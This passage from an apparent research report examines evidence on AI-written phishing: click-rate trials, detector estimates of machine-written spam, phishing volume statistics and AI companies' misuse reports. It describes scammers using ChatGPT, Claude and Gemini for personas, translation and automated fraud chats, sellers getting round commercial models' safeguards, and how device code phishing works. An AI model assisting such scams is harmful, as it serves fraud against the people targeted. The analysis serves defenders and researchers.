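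The story mattered even more in an experiment reported in *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worked with the security team of a large American public university, which sent monthly phishing tests to the university's staff, about 9,000 people by the end of 2023. People wrote the emails from January to October, and GPT-4 wrote those for November. The researchers helped design the last two rounds, which imitated lateral phishing. In this kind of attack, a scammer writes from inside the organisation, for example from a colleague's hijacked account.

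Unlike the other trials, this one also recorded how many people entered data on the page behind the link.

| Author and story | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supervisor asks for pictures for a presentation | 4,539 | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4: supervisor asks for ideas for a holiday party | 6,070 | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Human: personnel department urgently asks for contact details | 4,317 | 15.1% | 6.8% |
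| GPT-4: university announces new dining options | 2,925 | 4.0% | 0.2% |

Overall, 26.6% of recipients clicked on the human-written emails and 16.7% on those by GPT-4, but similar shares entered data (7.3% and 6.8%). Bethany and colleagues describe the two kinds of email as strikingly similar in effectiveness. That is fair for data entry, though the overall figures combine two pairs of emails with opposite results.

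In the supervisor emails, GPT-4's party email got far fewer clicks than the request for pictures but collected more data. About 44% of the people who clicked on the party email entered something, compared with 21% for the request for pictures. Click rates alone would have ranked the two emails in the wrong order for a scammer who wanted passwords. The stories may explain the difference, because someone who wants to add an idea to a shared list has a clear reason to log in.

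The second pair is hardly comparable, because an urgent request for an address and phone number gives people a reason to act, while a menu is easy to ignore and doesn't obviously call for a login. GPT-4's poor result there is more likely due to the scenario it was assigned than to its prose.

The result also depends on which months are compared. GPT-4's emails in November had a lower click rate than the human-written emails in October, but a higher one than those in any of the nine months before October, when rates ranged from 2.3% to 12.4%. The click rate more than tripled between September and November, but much of that rise came in October, when the researchers and the security team switched to lateral phishing and people still wrote the emails. The October round may also have lowered November's click rate, because anyone who entered data in October had to take further training, and other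 staff may have become more careful.

Larger trials have not settled the question either. In their review, Czybik and colleagues summarise a trial by Weinz and colleagues (2025), which covered 36,699 people across three organisations of different sizes. Click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in the smaller companies, and messages by language models did better than traditional phishing in some cases. Better wording could explain this, but so could different companies responding to different stories. Czybik and colleagues also cite a master's thesis by Sniegowski with 23,743 recipients, in which text by specially trained models often appeared more credible. An email can appear credible without leading anyone to click, so this doesn't establish a higher click rate.

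Small improvements are hard to detect. If better prose raised a click rate from 4% to 5%, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Each generic group at TU Braunschweig had fewer than 2,000. But that increase would give a bulk sender 25% more clicks from the same mailing, so better wording could still help scammers even though these trials showed no visible effect.

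The people who wrote the human versions in most of these trials also wrote well. They were security researchers or university staff who had years of experience with phishing and knew their recipients' institutions. A scammer working in a second language may write much worse and would have more to gain from a model. The closest any of these trials came to testing this was the 2023 comparison between GPT-4's gift-card email and an existing phishing email, in which GPT-4's email got about three more clicks. A better experiment would take badly written scams, have a model correct the language without changing the story, and send both versions to large random groups.

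### What personal details add

The evidence for personalisation is stronger. It includes the click rates at TU Braunschweig and some support from what participants said in the 101-person trial by Heiding and colleagues. About 40% of the people in the two automated groups who explained their reaction said that the personal content had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and none for the control. Participants commented equally favourably on the language and layout of the model's and the experts' emails, which suggests that the automated emails persuaded people more through personal facts than through better prose. However, participants gave these explanations afterwards, and the researchers worked together to categorise them without checking whether independent readers would agree.

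Personalising an email can also change its topic and sender. At TU Braunschweig, the models could write to one person about a conference and to another about a training course, each from a different invented sender. The generic emails sent everyone the same survey or password reset. Some of the gain may have come from finding a suitable topic for each person, and a scammer might achieve part of that with a few templates for different professions.

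Having more information about the recipient did not lead to more clicks. The click rate for personalised emails was about 12% to 13% among people with short or medium profiles but only 6.3% among people with long ones, barely above the rate for generic emails in that group. The results for generic emails don't suggest that people with a large online presence are more careful, since the groups with the shortest and longest profiles each clicked on 10 of 183. Something about the personalised emails themselves seems to have failed, although ten clicks per group is little evidence.

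Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled long profiles badly, leaving out concrete details in favour of general statements. Their measurements support this only weakly. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one. Emails based on long profiles also shared slightly less vocabulary with the profile. Alternatively, people with long profiles may mostly have been established academics, who get so many invitations to conferences and collaborations that they can easily ignore one more. The researchers lacked the information on participants' jobs needed to test this.

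One specialist personalised 100 emails by hand, using no more than five web pages per person and the same invented senders as the models. These emails had a rate of 24.2%, more than twice the models' rate. Allowing for the small sample, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 17%. With the same kind of information, a person who knew the field could evidently pick a more telling detail or a more plausible reason to write. But because one person wrote all the emails, the result might have been better or worse with another author.

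The two trials tested their models under very different conditions, which may explain why this result differs from the tie between model and experts in the 101-person trial. Heiding and colleagues used one of the best models of 2024 and told it each person's affiliation and field, while their experts sent everyone much the same invitation. Czybik and colleagues used small open models, which had to work out who owned an address from a handful of search results, and their human author tailored every email. In an informal trial with a few consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the small models, though the researchers did not measure clicks.

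The 24.2% is more a measure of what one expert could do in seven minutes than an upper limit on what better models could achieve, though Czybik and colleagues treat it as a limit. A current model can read far more than five pages about a person and writes much better than the models in any of these trials, so it might match or exceed that rate. How much it would gain depends on what is publicly known about the target.

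## Measurements of real mail: how much is machine-written, and whether there is more of it

The emails in those trials came from researchers or from software they controlled, so they don't show how often scammers use language models. Measuring that requires examining the mail scammers send, and nothing in an email reliably shows whether a person or a model wrote it. The most careful estimate so far is in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and fraudulent emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimate that by April 2025 language models wrote at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC), which they treat as a separate category.

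### Using old mail to calibrate a detector

Software that detects machine-written text flags some text that people wrote and misses some that models wrote. Both error rates vary with the kind of text, so a rate measured on student essays does not reliably predict the rate on spam.

Hao and colleagues measured their detectors' false-positive rate on Barracuda's older mail. People almost certainly wrote the scam emails that arrived before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a detector that flags 1% of them has a false-positive rate of 1% for this kind of text. To measure how much machine-written mail the detectors catch, the researchers also ran them on a varied set of emails they had generated with language models. They then applied the detectors to the mail that arrived after ChatGPT's release.

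The share of emails that a detector flags in a given month combines correct and mistaken flags:

q = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Here q is the share flagged, a is the share that models really wrote, t is the share of machine-written emails that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. Solving for a gives:

a = (q − f) / (t − f)

The error rates in this table are invented. It shows what they would imply if a detector flagged 51% of spam and 14% of BEC:

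| False-positive rate | Machine-written mail caught | True share of spam | True share of BEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50.5% | 13.1% |
| 1% | 80% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 48.4% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 45.6% | 4.4% |

The first two rows show why the method gives a lower bound. No detector catches every machine-written email, and each one missed lowers the flagged share relative to the true share. Hao and colleagues based their estimates on the most precise of three detectors, the one whose flags are most often right. Precise detectors tend to miss more because they flag only the clearest cases.

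The bound depends on the false-positive rate staying where it was in 2022. If people's own writing has since become more like a model's, perhaps because they copy phrases from machine-written text, the detector will wrongly flag more human-written mail now than it did then. The last two rows show that this would hardly affect the estimate for spam but could remove much of the estimate for BEC. A smaller error could make the estimates slightly too low. Some programmers had access to language models before ChatGPT, and if a few of them used one to write spam, the measured false-positive rate is slightly too high.

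All three detectors showed a steady increase after ChatGPT's release, so a quirk of one detector is unlikely to explain the trend. The data end in April 2025, and the machine-written share has probably grown since, as models have become cheaper and more widely used.

### Why the share is lower for BEC

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* attributes the slower growth in BEC to the precision these scams require, since they typically ask a particular senior person for a payment. Microsoft's data suggest a simpler reason. Each month in the first half of 2026, 82% to 92% of the opening messages in BEC scams were generic lines such as "Are you at your desk?", which scammers can write without a language model. A detector also has almost nothing to measure in a five-word message.

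Scammers have more to write after the target replies. A collection of blocked mail probably contains few of these later messages, because the conversation doesn't happen when a filter blocks the opening message. The 14% may therefore understate how much scammers use models over a whole BEC scam.

Bulk senders have a stronger reason to use a model, because providers can recognise repeated text and a model can vary it with little effort. The 51% is also a share of emails, not senders, so a few large operations could account for much of it, and the share could jump if one more adopted a model.

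### What the machine-written emails were like

The emails that the detector attributed to models were more formal than the rest, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language, but were no more urgent. Hao and colleagues conclude that scammers use models to polish their emails, and Barracuda points out that this helps people whose first language differs from their targets'. Most recipients in the data were in countries where English is widely spoken. The detector doesn't distinguish between emails that a model wrote from scratch and emails that a person drafted and a model corrected, so "generated" in the headline figures covers both.

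The researchers also found groups of emails that appeared to be rewordings of one message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send out several versions of an advertisement and keep the one that performs best. The emails are evidence that senders used several versions, but not that they recorded which did better and then used it more. The senders may have varied the wording just to avoid sending identical copies, as botnet operators did.

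The lead author, Wei Hao, said that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao also named evading spam filters as a main purpose. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the emails don't record their senders' motives. The evidence on strategy is also fairly narrow, because comparing levels of urgency tests for a change in only one familiar tactic. It could miss a new kind of story told in an equally urgent tone.

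Barracuda adds that better language likely helps these emails get past filters and persuade recipients. Its data can't show either effect, because they cover only emails its filters detected and don't measure how recipients reacted.

### The mail that filters missed

The same limitation affects the estimates. Suppose a filter catches 99% of human-written spam but only 90% of machine-written spam, and that models wrote 51% of what it catches. Models would then have written 53% of all the spam sent, close to the 51% estimate, but 92% of the spam that got through. If the two catch rates were swapped, models would have written 49% of the spam sent and 9% of the spam that got through.

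A collection of caught mail can therefore give a good estimate of what scammers send but an almost useless one of what people receive. Data from one company's detections don't fully support Barracuda's title, which refers to spam "in your inbox", or its claim about the average junk folder. The laboratory tests don't show which of the two cases is more realistic. Several filters missed more rewritten phishing than ordinary phishing, but in the DataPhish experiment most detectors caught slightly more of the rewritten phishing.

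User reports are one of the few sources of information on unwanted email that filters miss. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also filters email, counted customer reports of phishing disguised as a sales approach that its system had passed as clean. The average fell 20%, from 965 reports a day in the third quarter of 2025 to 769 in the fourth, which Cloudflare credits to new detection models aimed at this kind of scam. The company says these messages often evade filters because they closely resemble real business email. The count doesn't separate machine-written messages from human-written ones, and it leaves out scams that nobody reported.

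### Higher estimates from security companies

Other published figures are much higher. KnowBe4, which sells security training, reports that 82% of phishing emails show some use of AI. Slavin, in *AI-Powered Phishing in 2026*, writes that more than 80% of all social engineering is AI-supported and credits the figure to the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

These figures don't necessarily contradict the 51%, because they cover phishing or social engineering instead of spam, and "some use of AI" or "AI-supported" could include a translated sentence, a cloned voice or a generated picture. Comparing them with the estimate by Hao and colleagues would require knowing what counted as use of AI and how often the same test flags scams from before ChatGPT.

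KnowBe4's *Analysis of Phishing Emails Shows High Likelihood They Were Written By AI* describes how another security company, Abnormal, judged whether individual emails were machine-written. Its software used language models to predict each word from the words before it, and coloured the word green if it was among the ten most likely choices. KnowBe4 calls the mostly green result "pretty damning". But scammers have long copied the stock phrases of bank notices and invoices, which are predictable whoever writes them. Running the test on phishing from 2021 would show how often it misclassifies human writing as machine-written.

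Mimecast, an email security company, trained a classifier to separate human-written from machine-written email. Its tests, described in *How ChatGPT upended email*, included 70,000 emails written by people and 17,000 generated by models. The company then applied the classifier to a sample of general email, without singling out malicious messages. The increase it found in machine-written email includes messages that office workers used a model to write to their colleagues, so it can't be read as a trend in phishing.

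News coverage has blurred the categories further. Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* reports the 51% as the AI-generated share of "all malicious and spam emails", although the estimate for business email compromise (BEC) was 14%.

### Phishing sites since ChatGPT

A growing machine-written share doesn't show whether scammers are sending more email. The longest of the recent series on volume comes from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects phishing emails and links from its members and the public. The APWG counts websites, so all the links that lead to essentially the same site count as one attack, however many emails advertise it.

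APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives the latest total, and the others come from its earlier announcements:

| Quarter | Phishing attacks (sites) |
|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 1.28 million |
| Q1 2025 | 1,003,924 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| Q3 2025 | 892,494 |
| Q4 2025 | 853,244 |
| Q1 2026 | 971,181 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,069,681 |

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, APWG counted 597,789 phishing attacks. No later month has come close, even though models have become far more capable and cheaper to use, which weakens the case for blaming GPT-4 for the April count. The total for the second quarter of 2026 was 16% lower than for the same quarter of 2023. APWG says the yearly total rose only slightly, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025, though its quarterly counts for 2025 add up to nearly 3.9 million.

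A count of sites could miss a large increase in email, since ten times as many messages could advertise the same number of sites. APWG also counts email campaigns, which it distinguishes by their subject lines. This measure should respond more strongly to machine rewriting, because a sender who varies the subject line with a model would appear to be running many campaigns. The count fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second quarter. Part of these swings may come from reporting, since some mail systems treat forwarded phishing emails as dangerous and stop users from sending them to APWG.

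In 2023 the security company SlashNext reported a much larger increase, a 1,265% rise in phishing emails, or nearly fourteen times as many. Headlines linked the rise to ChatGPT. The figure is widely quoted, and *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper on software that answers scammers, still lists it among its references. APWG's figures for the years since show no comparable rise, and a security company's detections can also rise because it has gained customers or improved its product.

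### Emails detected by Microsoft

The number of phishing emails Microsoft detects is a more direct measure of volume. It was about 8.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) gives a total of 7.6 billion for the second quarter, and the monthly number fell from 2.9 billion in January to 2.4 billion in June.

Microsoft devotes much of its analysis to a phishing service it disrupted in March. That service accounted for an average of 15.1 million emails a month in late 2025, well under 1% of the total, so its decline can't explain a fall of 500 million emails a month.

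Microsoft (2026) says it screens 5.2 billion emails a day. If both figures cover the same mail, about 1.6% of it is phishing, far more than the one in 1,000 assumed in the earlier example of false alarms. With a detector that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail, 61% of the flagged messages would be phishing, compared with 9% in that example. Sender and link checks probably remove much of this phishing before it reaches a text detector.

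In November 2026 Microsoft reported a sharp rise in phishing email at the end of the third quarter, which ended the decline. Other counts had risen earlier. APWG's monthly total rose by a third in June, to 425,808, the month Microsoft's count reached its lowest point of the year so far. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which combines reports from several feeds, recorded 43% more phishing reports from May to July than in the previous three months. Its count of attacks had been falling until then, from 1.30 million between August and October 2025 to 1.03 million between February and April 2026.

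Phishing may well have increased in the second half of 2026. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing Threat Trends Report, Vol. 8* (2026) advertises a rise of 29.8% for the year. But the organisations reporting a rise disagree about when it began, so it is hard to connect to the release of any particular model.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's figures cover people who noticed a scam and reported it, so they are closer to actual harm:

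| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| BEC complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| BEC losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |

Phishing complaints fell by 36% in two years, while the machine-written share of spam was rising. People may have received less phishing, or they may have stopped reporting it. Reported losses from phishing rose steeply over the same period, so the fall in complaints doesn't mean phishing did less damage.

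BEC complaints did not change between 2023 and 2024, then rose by nearly 16% in 2025. Losses rose by 10% that year but were only 3% higher than in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Several crimes that depend less on email grew faster. Complaints about government impersonation, for example, rose by 87%. Part of the increase in BEC may therefore reflect a general rise in fraud or in reporting.

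In 2025 the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints with a connection to AI, or 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses and BEC for just over $30 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The BEC figure is about 1% of all BEC losses and includes scams that used cloned voices.

The FBI warns that its AI figures could be too low. Someone who pays a false invoice usually can't tell whether AI wrote the email, so the category depends on victims noticing AI. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* notes that the FBI did not track the category in 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

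### How the share can rise while volume stays flat

If existing spammers start using a model to write the emails they would have sent anyway, the machine-written share rises but the total number of emails doesn't change. A group that sends 1,000 emails a day might write all of them by hand in 2022 and have a model write 510 of them in 2025.

If machine-written emails came on top of an unchanged number of human-written ones, a machine-written share of a would put the total at 1 / (1 − a) times its old level. At a share of 51%, spam would have more than doubled by April 2025. None of the series above counts all spam, so they can't rule this out directly. But if phishing had followed the same pattern, there would have been an extra billion or more phishing emails a month while the numbers of phishing sites and complaints stayed roughly level or fell. Most of the 51% probably replaced human-written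 spam rather than adding to it.

Substitution is also plausible because writing never limited how much email bulk senders could send. To send more, an operation like Storm would have needed more hijacked computers and domains, which a language model does not provide.

For BEC, the same formula gives an increase of just 16%. This matches the rise in complaints in 2025, but the match is weak evidence because the machine-written share of BEC had been growing since late 2022, while complaints stayed level until 2024.

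Totals can also hide growth in targeted scams, where writing takes up more of the scammer's time. Microsoft detected 3.9 million BEC emails in June 2026, compared with 2.4 billion phishing emails. Three times as many BEC emails that month would have raised the combined total by about a third of 1%.

### Attributing a trend to AI

Separate counts of BEC would reveal such a change, but a few senders can dominate them. Microsoft detected nearly 9 million BEC emails in April 2026, more than twice as many as in any previous month, and only 3.4 million in May. It attributes the spike to a small number of large campaigns. Fortra, a security company that contributes to APWG's reports, saw an 88% increase in BEC scams involving wire transfers in the second quarter, much of it from one gang that sends fake invoices for executive coaching. But Microsoft saw invoice requests fall that quarter to their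 lowest level in more than a year. The two companies protect different customers and may classify scams differently, so a trend in one company's data may not hold for BEC in general.

Ordinary automation can also look like the work of AI. On 1 June 2026, one scammer reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The scammer posed first as sales executives who wanted customer records, then as company heads who wanted their salary paid into a new account. Microsoft found that a script had generated the emails by inserting names and addresses into templates, which doesn't require a language model, and its analysis doesn't mention one.

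Scammers may also have put more effort into other channels. In December 2025, APWG (2025) reported fewer phishing campaigns by email but growing use of text messages and QR codes. Phishing by text message then grew by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to one of APWG's members. Microsoft found that weekly attempts at fraudulent calls through Teams, its workplace chat service, had risen by the end of June to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. If models have made scammers more productive, a count of emails may miss the extra scams.

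Comparing languages would be a better way to test whether language models increased the volume of phishing than comparing dates. Companies release new models so often that almost any rise in phishing will follow one of them, so timing can't settle the question. Before ChatGPT, a scammer who wrote poor Finnish or Japanese had few good ways to produce a convincing email in those languages, while there was plenty of existing English text to copy. If models increased phishing by removing that barrier, it should have grown faster in those languages than in English after 2022. A large mail provider could check this with data it already has, if it used the same detection method throughout.

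## Reports from investigators, AI companies and criminal markets

Companies that run language models can often see what scammers ask the models to do, which nobody can learn from counting scam emails. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. The scam cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve translation, invented personas and long conversations with targets. Few of these scammers seem to have wanted a model just to reword an email.

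### What scammers used the models for

The four cases in the table come from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

| Who | Model | What they used it for | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam network in Cambodia | ChatGPT | Writing and translating messages to targets, creating personas, forging documents | Perhaps hundreds of targets |
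| Operator of more than 20 dating apps, based in China | Claude | Chatting with users in the name of invented people | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| APT42, an Iranian state group | Gemini | Researching targets, devising personas, translating | Not given |
| Russian espionage group | Claude | Setting up domains and servers, sending phishing emails, checking for successful break-ins | More than 20 organisations targeted |

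All three companies say they shut down the activity they found. OpenAI and Anthropic also passed information to authorities and other companies.

Members of the Cambodian network posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling sites and police officers, mostly on messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. They also used ChatGPT for office work, including translating messages between staff and recording workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape, so some of the people who wrote the scam messages may have been trafficking victims. OpenAI based its estimate of hundreds of targets on the scammers' messages. It could not verify their references to victims who had lost thousands of dollars.

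OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that networks probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used its models for tasks including scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. Most such networks seem to have used the models manually. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) treats as unusual a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, that combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot.

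The dating-app operator automated far more of the work. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented people talking with users and about 2.36 million messages from Claude, nearly 170,000 a day. Each recipient got an average of at most about 94. Users had to buy more messages once they ran out, so the operator made money simply by keeping conversations going. The operator also recruited real people, about one for every three invented ones, for the video calls and social media follows that convinced users the app was genuine.

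Neither of these operations depended on email, and both used a model mainly after the first contact. Filter tests and click rates measure only the first message, so they would miss most of what the model contributed. They may also miss most of a model's contribution to business email compromise (BEC), where most of the writing comes after the target replies.

The state groups' activity is closer to classic spear phishing. APT42 used Gemini to find official email addresses, and gave it a target's biography so that it could suggest a persona or story likely to get an answer. A North Korean group that impersonates recruiters looked up job roles and salaries at security and defence companies. Google connected the requests of one group, which it calls UNC6418, directly to an attack. The group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing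 emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

Several of these tasks happen before anyone writes an email. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers, like other users, use language models most often for research and troubleshooting. Some asked the models how finance or personnel departments at large companies are structured, which helps a scammer decide whom to write to and whom to impersonate. The trials with volunteers and university staff suggest that such facts raise click rates more than polished prose does.

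The Russian group went furthest in using AI for more than writing. Its software used Claude to register domains, set up mail servers, send the phishing emails and watch for accounts that had been broken into, while a person stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations. Domains and servers are among the things that used to limit how much email bulk senders could send. They still cost money, but a model can do much of the work of setting them up.

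Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Anthropic blocked attempts to use Claude to draft tailored phishing emails. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users wanted help with phishing. OpenAI also found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Google likewise reported in February 2026 that state groups had become more productive but had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities".

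### Whether phishing is a shrinking part of misuse

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of the users had developed malware with Claude. Use for phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes this to suggest that attackers have moved on from better-written lures to more significant uses of AI.

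The data only weakly support that conclusion. By the same measure, the development of attack tools, a category that includes malware, fell by 12%, so the decline was not specific to phishing. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, and 80% of those users had misused Claude Code, a programming tool that someone who wants an email polished has little reason to use. Anthropic's reports treat scams and fraud as a separate area from cyber operations, so people like the dating-app operator may not be in the sample.

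### EvilTokens, a phishing service

Criminals can also buy phishing as a service, and the best-known recent example is EvilTokens. Its sellers offer a ready-made kit for breaking into Microsoft 365 accounts and tools for exploiting them afterwards. *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, a June 2026 report by the security company Huntress, linked the service to a 1,380% rise in one kind of attack.

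That attack, device code phishing, abuses a sign-in method for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as smart televisions. Normally the device shows a code, which its owner enters on a genuine login page using a phone or computer. In the attack, the scammer starts the sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the code. The victim logs in on Microsoft's real site and completes any second check. Microsoft then issues the scammer an access token, which opens the account without a password.

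A passkey doesn't prevent device code phishing, because the victim is on the genuine site. Huntress still recommends passkeys, which are useful against other kinds of phishing. Organisations can stop device code phishing by turning off device code sign-in for everyone who doesn't need it.

IT Security Guru's *AI-Powered Phishing Attacks Surge 1,380% as Criminal Platforms Render MFA Obsolete* (2026) lists three products: the device code kit at $1,500, and two others, at $600 and $1,000, that appear from their names to be tools for sending email. According to an earlier post by Huntress, buyers of the kit also pay a $500 maintenance fee. Press reports give the price as a subscription from $600, but that is the price of the cheapest product, not the kit.

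The largest wave that Huntress describes began on 2 March 2026 and reached 344 organisations in five countries within 16 days. Most of the suspicious logins came through Railway, a reputable hosting service. Huntress blocked Railway's addresses for eligible customers, and IT Security Guru credits the block with preventing more than 600 incidents. The attackers moved to another host within days.

### What the 1,380% rise measures

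Huntress compared the device code phishing it detected from January to April 2026 with what it detected from July to December 2025. The comparison covers one technique among one company's customers, so it does not show how phishing in general changed. Microsoft's monthly count of phishing emails was falling for much of the same period.

A rise of 1,380% means 14.8 times as many attacks, but Huntress compared four months of 2026 with six months of 2025. The monthly rate rose about 22-fold if Huntress compared totals, or 14.8-fold if it compared monthly averages. Huntress' summary of the report gives only the percentage, so the increase could have been from 10 attacks to 148 or from 1,000 to 14,800.

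Other counts put the rise between tenfold and 37-fold. IT Security Guru cites a tenfold increase in attempts that Huntress and Microsoft recorded between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, reported in April that attacks were up 37 times. *EvilTokens*, by the security company mnemonic, reports device code phishing against the company's customers on a scale it had not experienced before. The technique clearly became much more common, but it started from a low baseline, and small changes in that baseline make a large difference to the multiple.

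The 1,380% rise that Huntress measured covers all device code phishing, and ThaiCERT lists at least 11 kits that offer this type of attack. Some coverage credits the whole rise to EvilTokens, including *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), whose headline attributes a 1,380% increase in "AI-enabled attacks" to the group.

Huntress linked 57.5% of the attacks it observed to two hosts, Railway and BL Networks, that the EvilTokens attackers used. If that share applies to the 2026 attacks, the remaining 42.5% would still be more than six times the 2025 total. The share is only a rough estimate of EvilTokens' contribution, because its customers could have used other hosts and other criminals could have used these two.

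### How much of the rise AI explains

Huntress argues that AI wrote the phishing emails, mainly because no two were identical across the 344 organisations. Axios is more cautious, writing in *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) that the variety suggests generative AI. Uniqueness alone is weak evidence, since templates and word lists can also make every message different.

The content of the emails is better evidence. Huntress describes construction bids and document-signing requests that used real company names and suited the victims' work. The sellers of EvilTokens also advertise AI for tailoring lures and getting past email filters. A language model could write such emails, but so could a person with a business directory and a template for each trade. The advertisements don't show how many buyers used the feature or whether it worked.

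Devendorf (2026) contradicts Huntress in *EvilTokens*, an analysis for the email security company Abnormal, writing that AI is reading the victims' mail, not writing the phishing emails. Once a buyer has access to an account, the platform uses Meta's Llama model to summarise the account's emails and pick out account numbers, payment amounts and deadlines. It uses an OpenAI service to translate messages.

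Devendorf's analysis appeared in April, after the March wave in which Huntress found the varied emails, so a later product update can't explain the disagreement. The two companies may have observed different buyers of the same kit, since buyers can choose their own lures. No one can tell how much the AI writing feature added without comparing buyers who used it with buyers who didn't.

Both agree that AI helps attackers once they have access to an account. Huntress found that the platform could search a victim's inbox, calendar and documents for payments in progress and draft fraudulent requests in the victim's own style. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, examined ARToken, a related control panel that combines device code phishing with tools for reading mail, running BEC scams and stealing files. Michael Kelley of Talos, quoted by CyberScoop, called it "a complete BEC operations environment".

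This use of AI comes after the attacks that Huntress counted, so it can't have made any of them succeed, but it could have contributed to the rise indirectly. If a model can find the one unpaid invoice in a mailbox of 20,000 emails, each stolen account is worth more, and more people will pay $1,500 for a kit that steals accounts.

Packaging and infrastructure explain much of the rest. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* notes that device code phishing is about six years old and that rival services have begun adding it to their products. According to mnemonic, the attack once took more manual work, and services like EvilTokens make it easier to run at scale and for less capable criminals to use. Huntress also credits AI with removing a time limit that had held the technique back, but ordinary automation can do that.

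The emails had other advantages besides their wording. Devendorf found that they came from hijacked business accounts and passed all three authentication checks. Huntress found links that ran through the addresses of well-known security companies and led to pages on reputable hosting services. Microsoft's risk scoring flagged none of the incidents linked to Railway, according to IT Security Guru.

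The timing also suggests that text generation was not the main cause. Language models could write a convincing business email by 2023, but device code phishing increased sharply only in 2026, as criminals began to sell kits for it. AI-written emails may have helped, but they probably account for a small part of the increase.

### Criminal versions of language models

Some sellers offer criminals language models that they say are their own and free of the restrictions on commercial models. Google investigated one such service, Xanthorox, which was advertised as an independent model, and found that it ran on open-source tools and commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had circumvented. Its buyers were therefore paying extra for models that mainstream companies run and can cut off.

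Other sellers cheat their customers. Anthropic found one who advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and collected the Anthropic login details of everyone who signed up. Advertisements for criminal AI are therefore poor evidence of what the products can do or how many scammers use AI.

The market for access to ordinary commercial models seems more substantial. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers were getting anonymous access to leading models through professional intermediaries. The dating-app operator also used resellers, which let it keep replacing accounts. Some services sell finished text rather than access. Anthropic describes a 2025 case in which someone ran a bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers.

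Resale makes bans less effective. When a company closes an account that belongs to a reseller, the scammer using it can switch to another, and the company may not recognise that it is the same person. OpenAI says only that it made it harder for the Cambodian network to return. None of the companies reports how much less a scam operation earned or how many fewer people it contacted after losing access to a model.

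### What the case reports leave out

AI companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A scammer who asks a model to improve the English in a clumsy email is neither notable nor novel, and may look like any other user writing in a second language. The most common uses could therefore be almost absent from the reports. The reports are evidence that a use exists, but not of how widespread it is. The estimate that models wrote about half of the spam in Barracuda's data suggests that simple writing and rewording are far more common than the published cases imply.

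Chance also affects which cases are discovered. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, so an operation that worked only by email might have gone unnoticed. The dating-app operator's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companionship app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude replied in character. A scam built from harmless-looking requests is less likely to appear in a misuse report than one whose operator openly asks for phishing emails.

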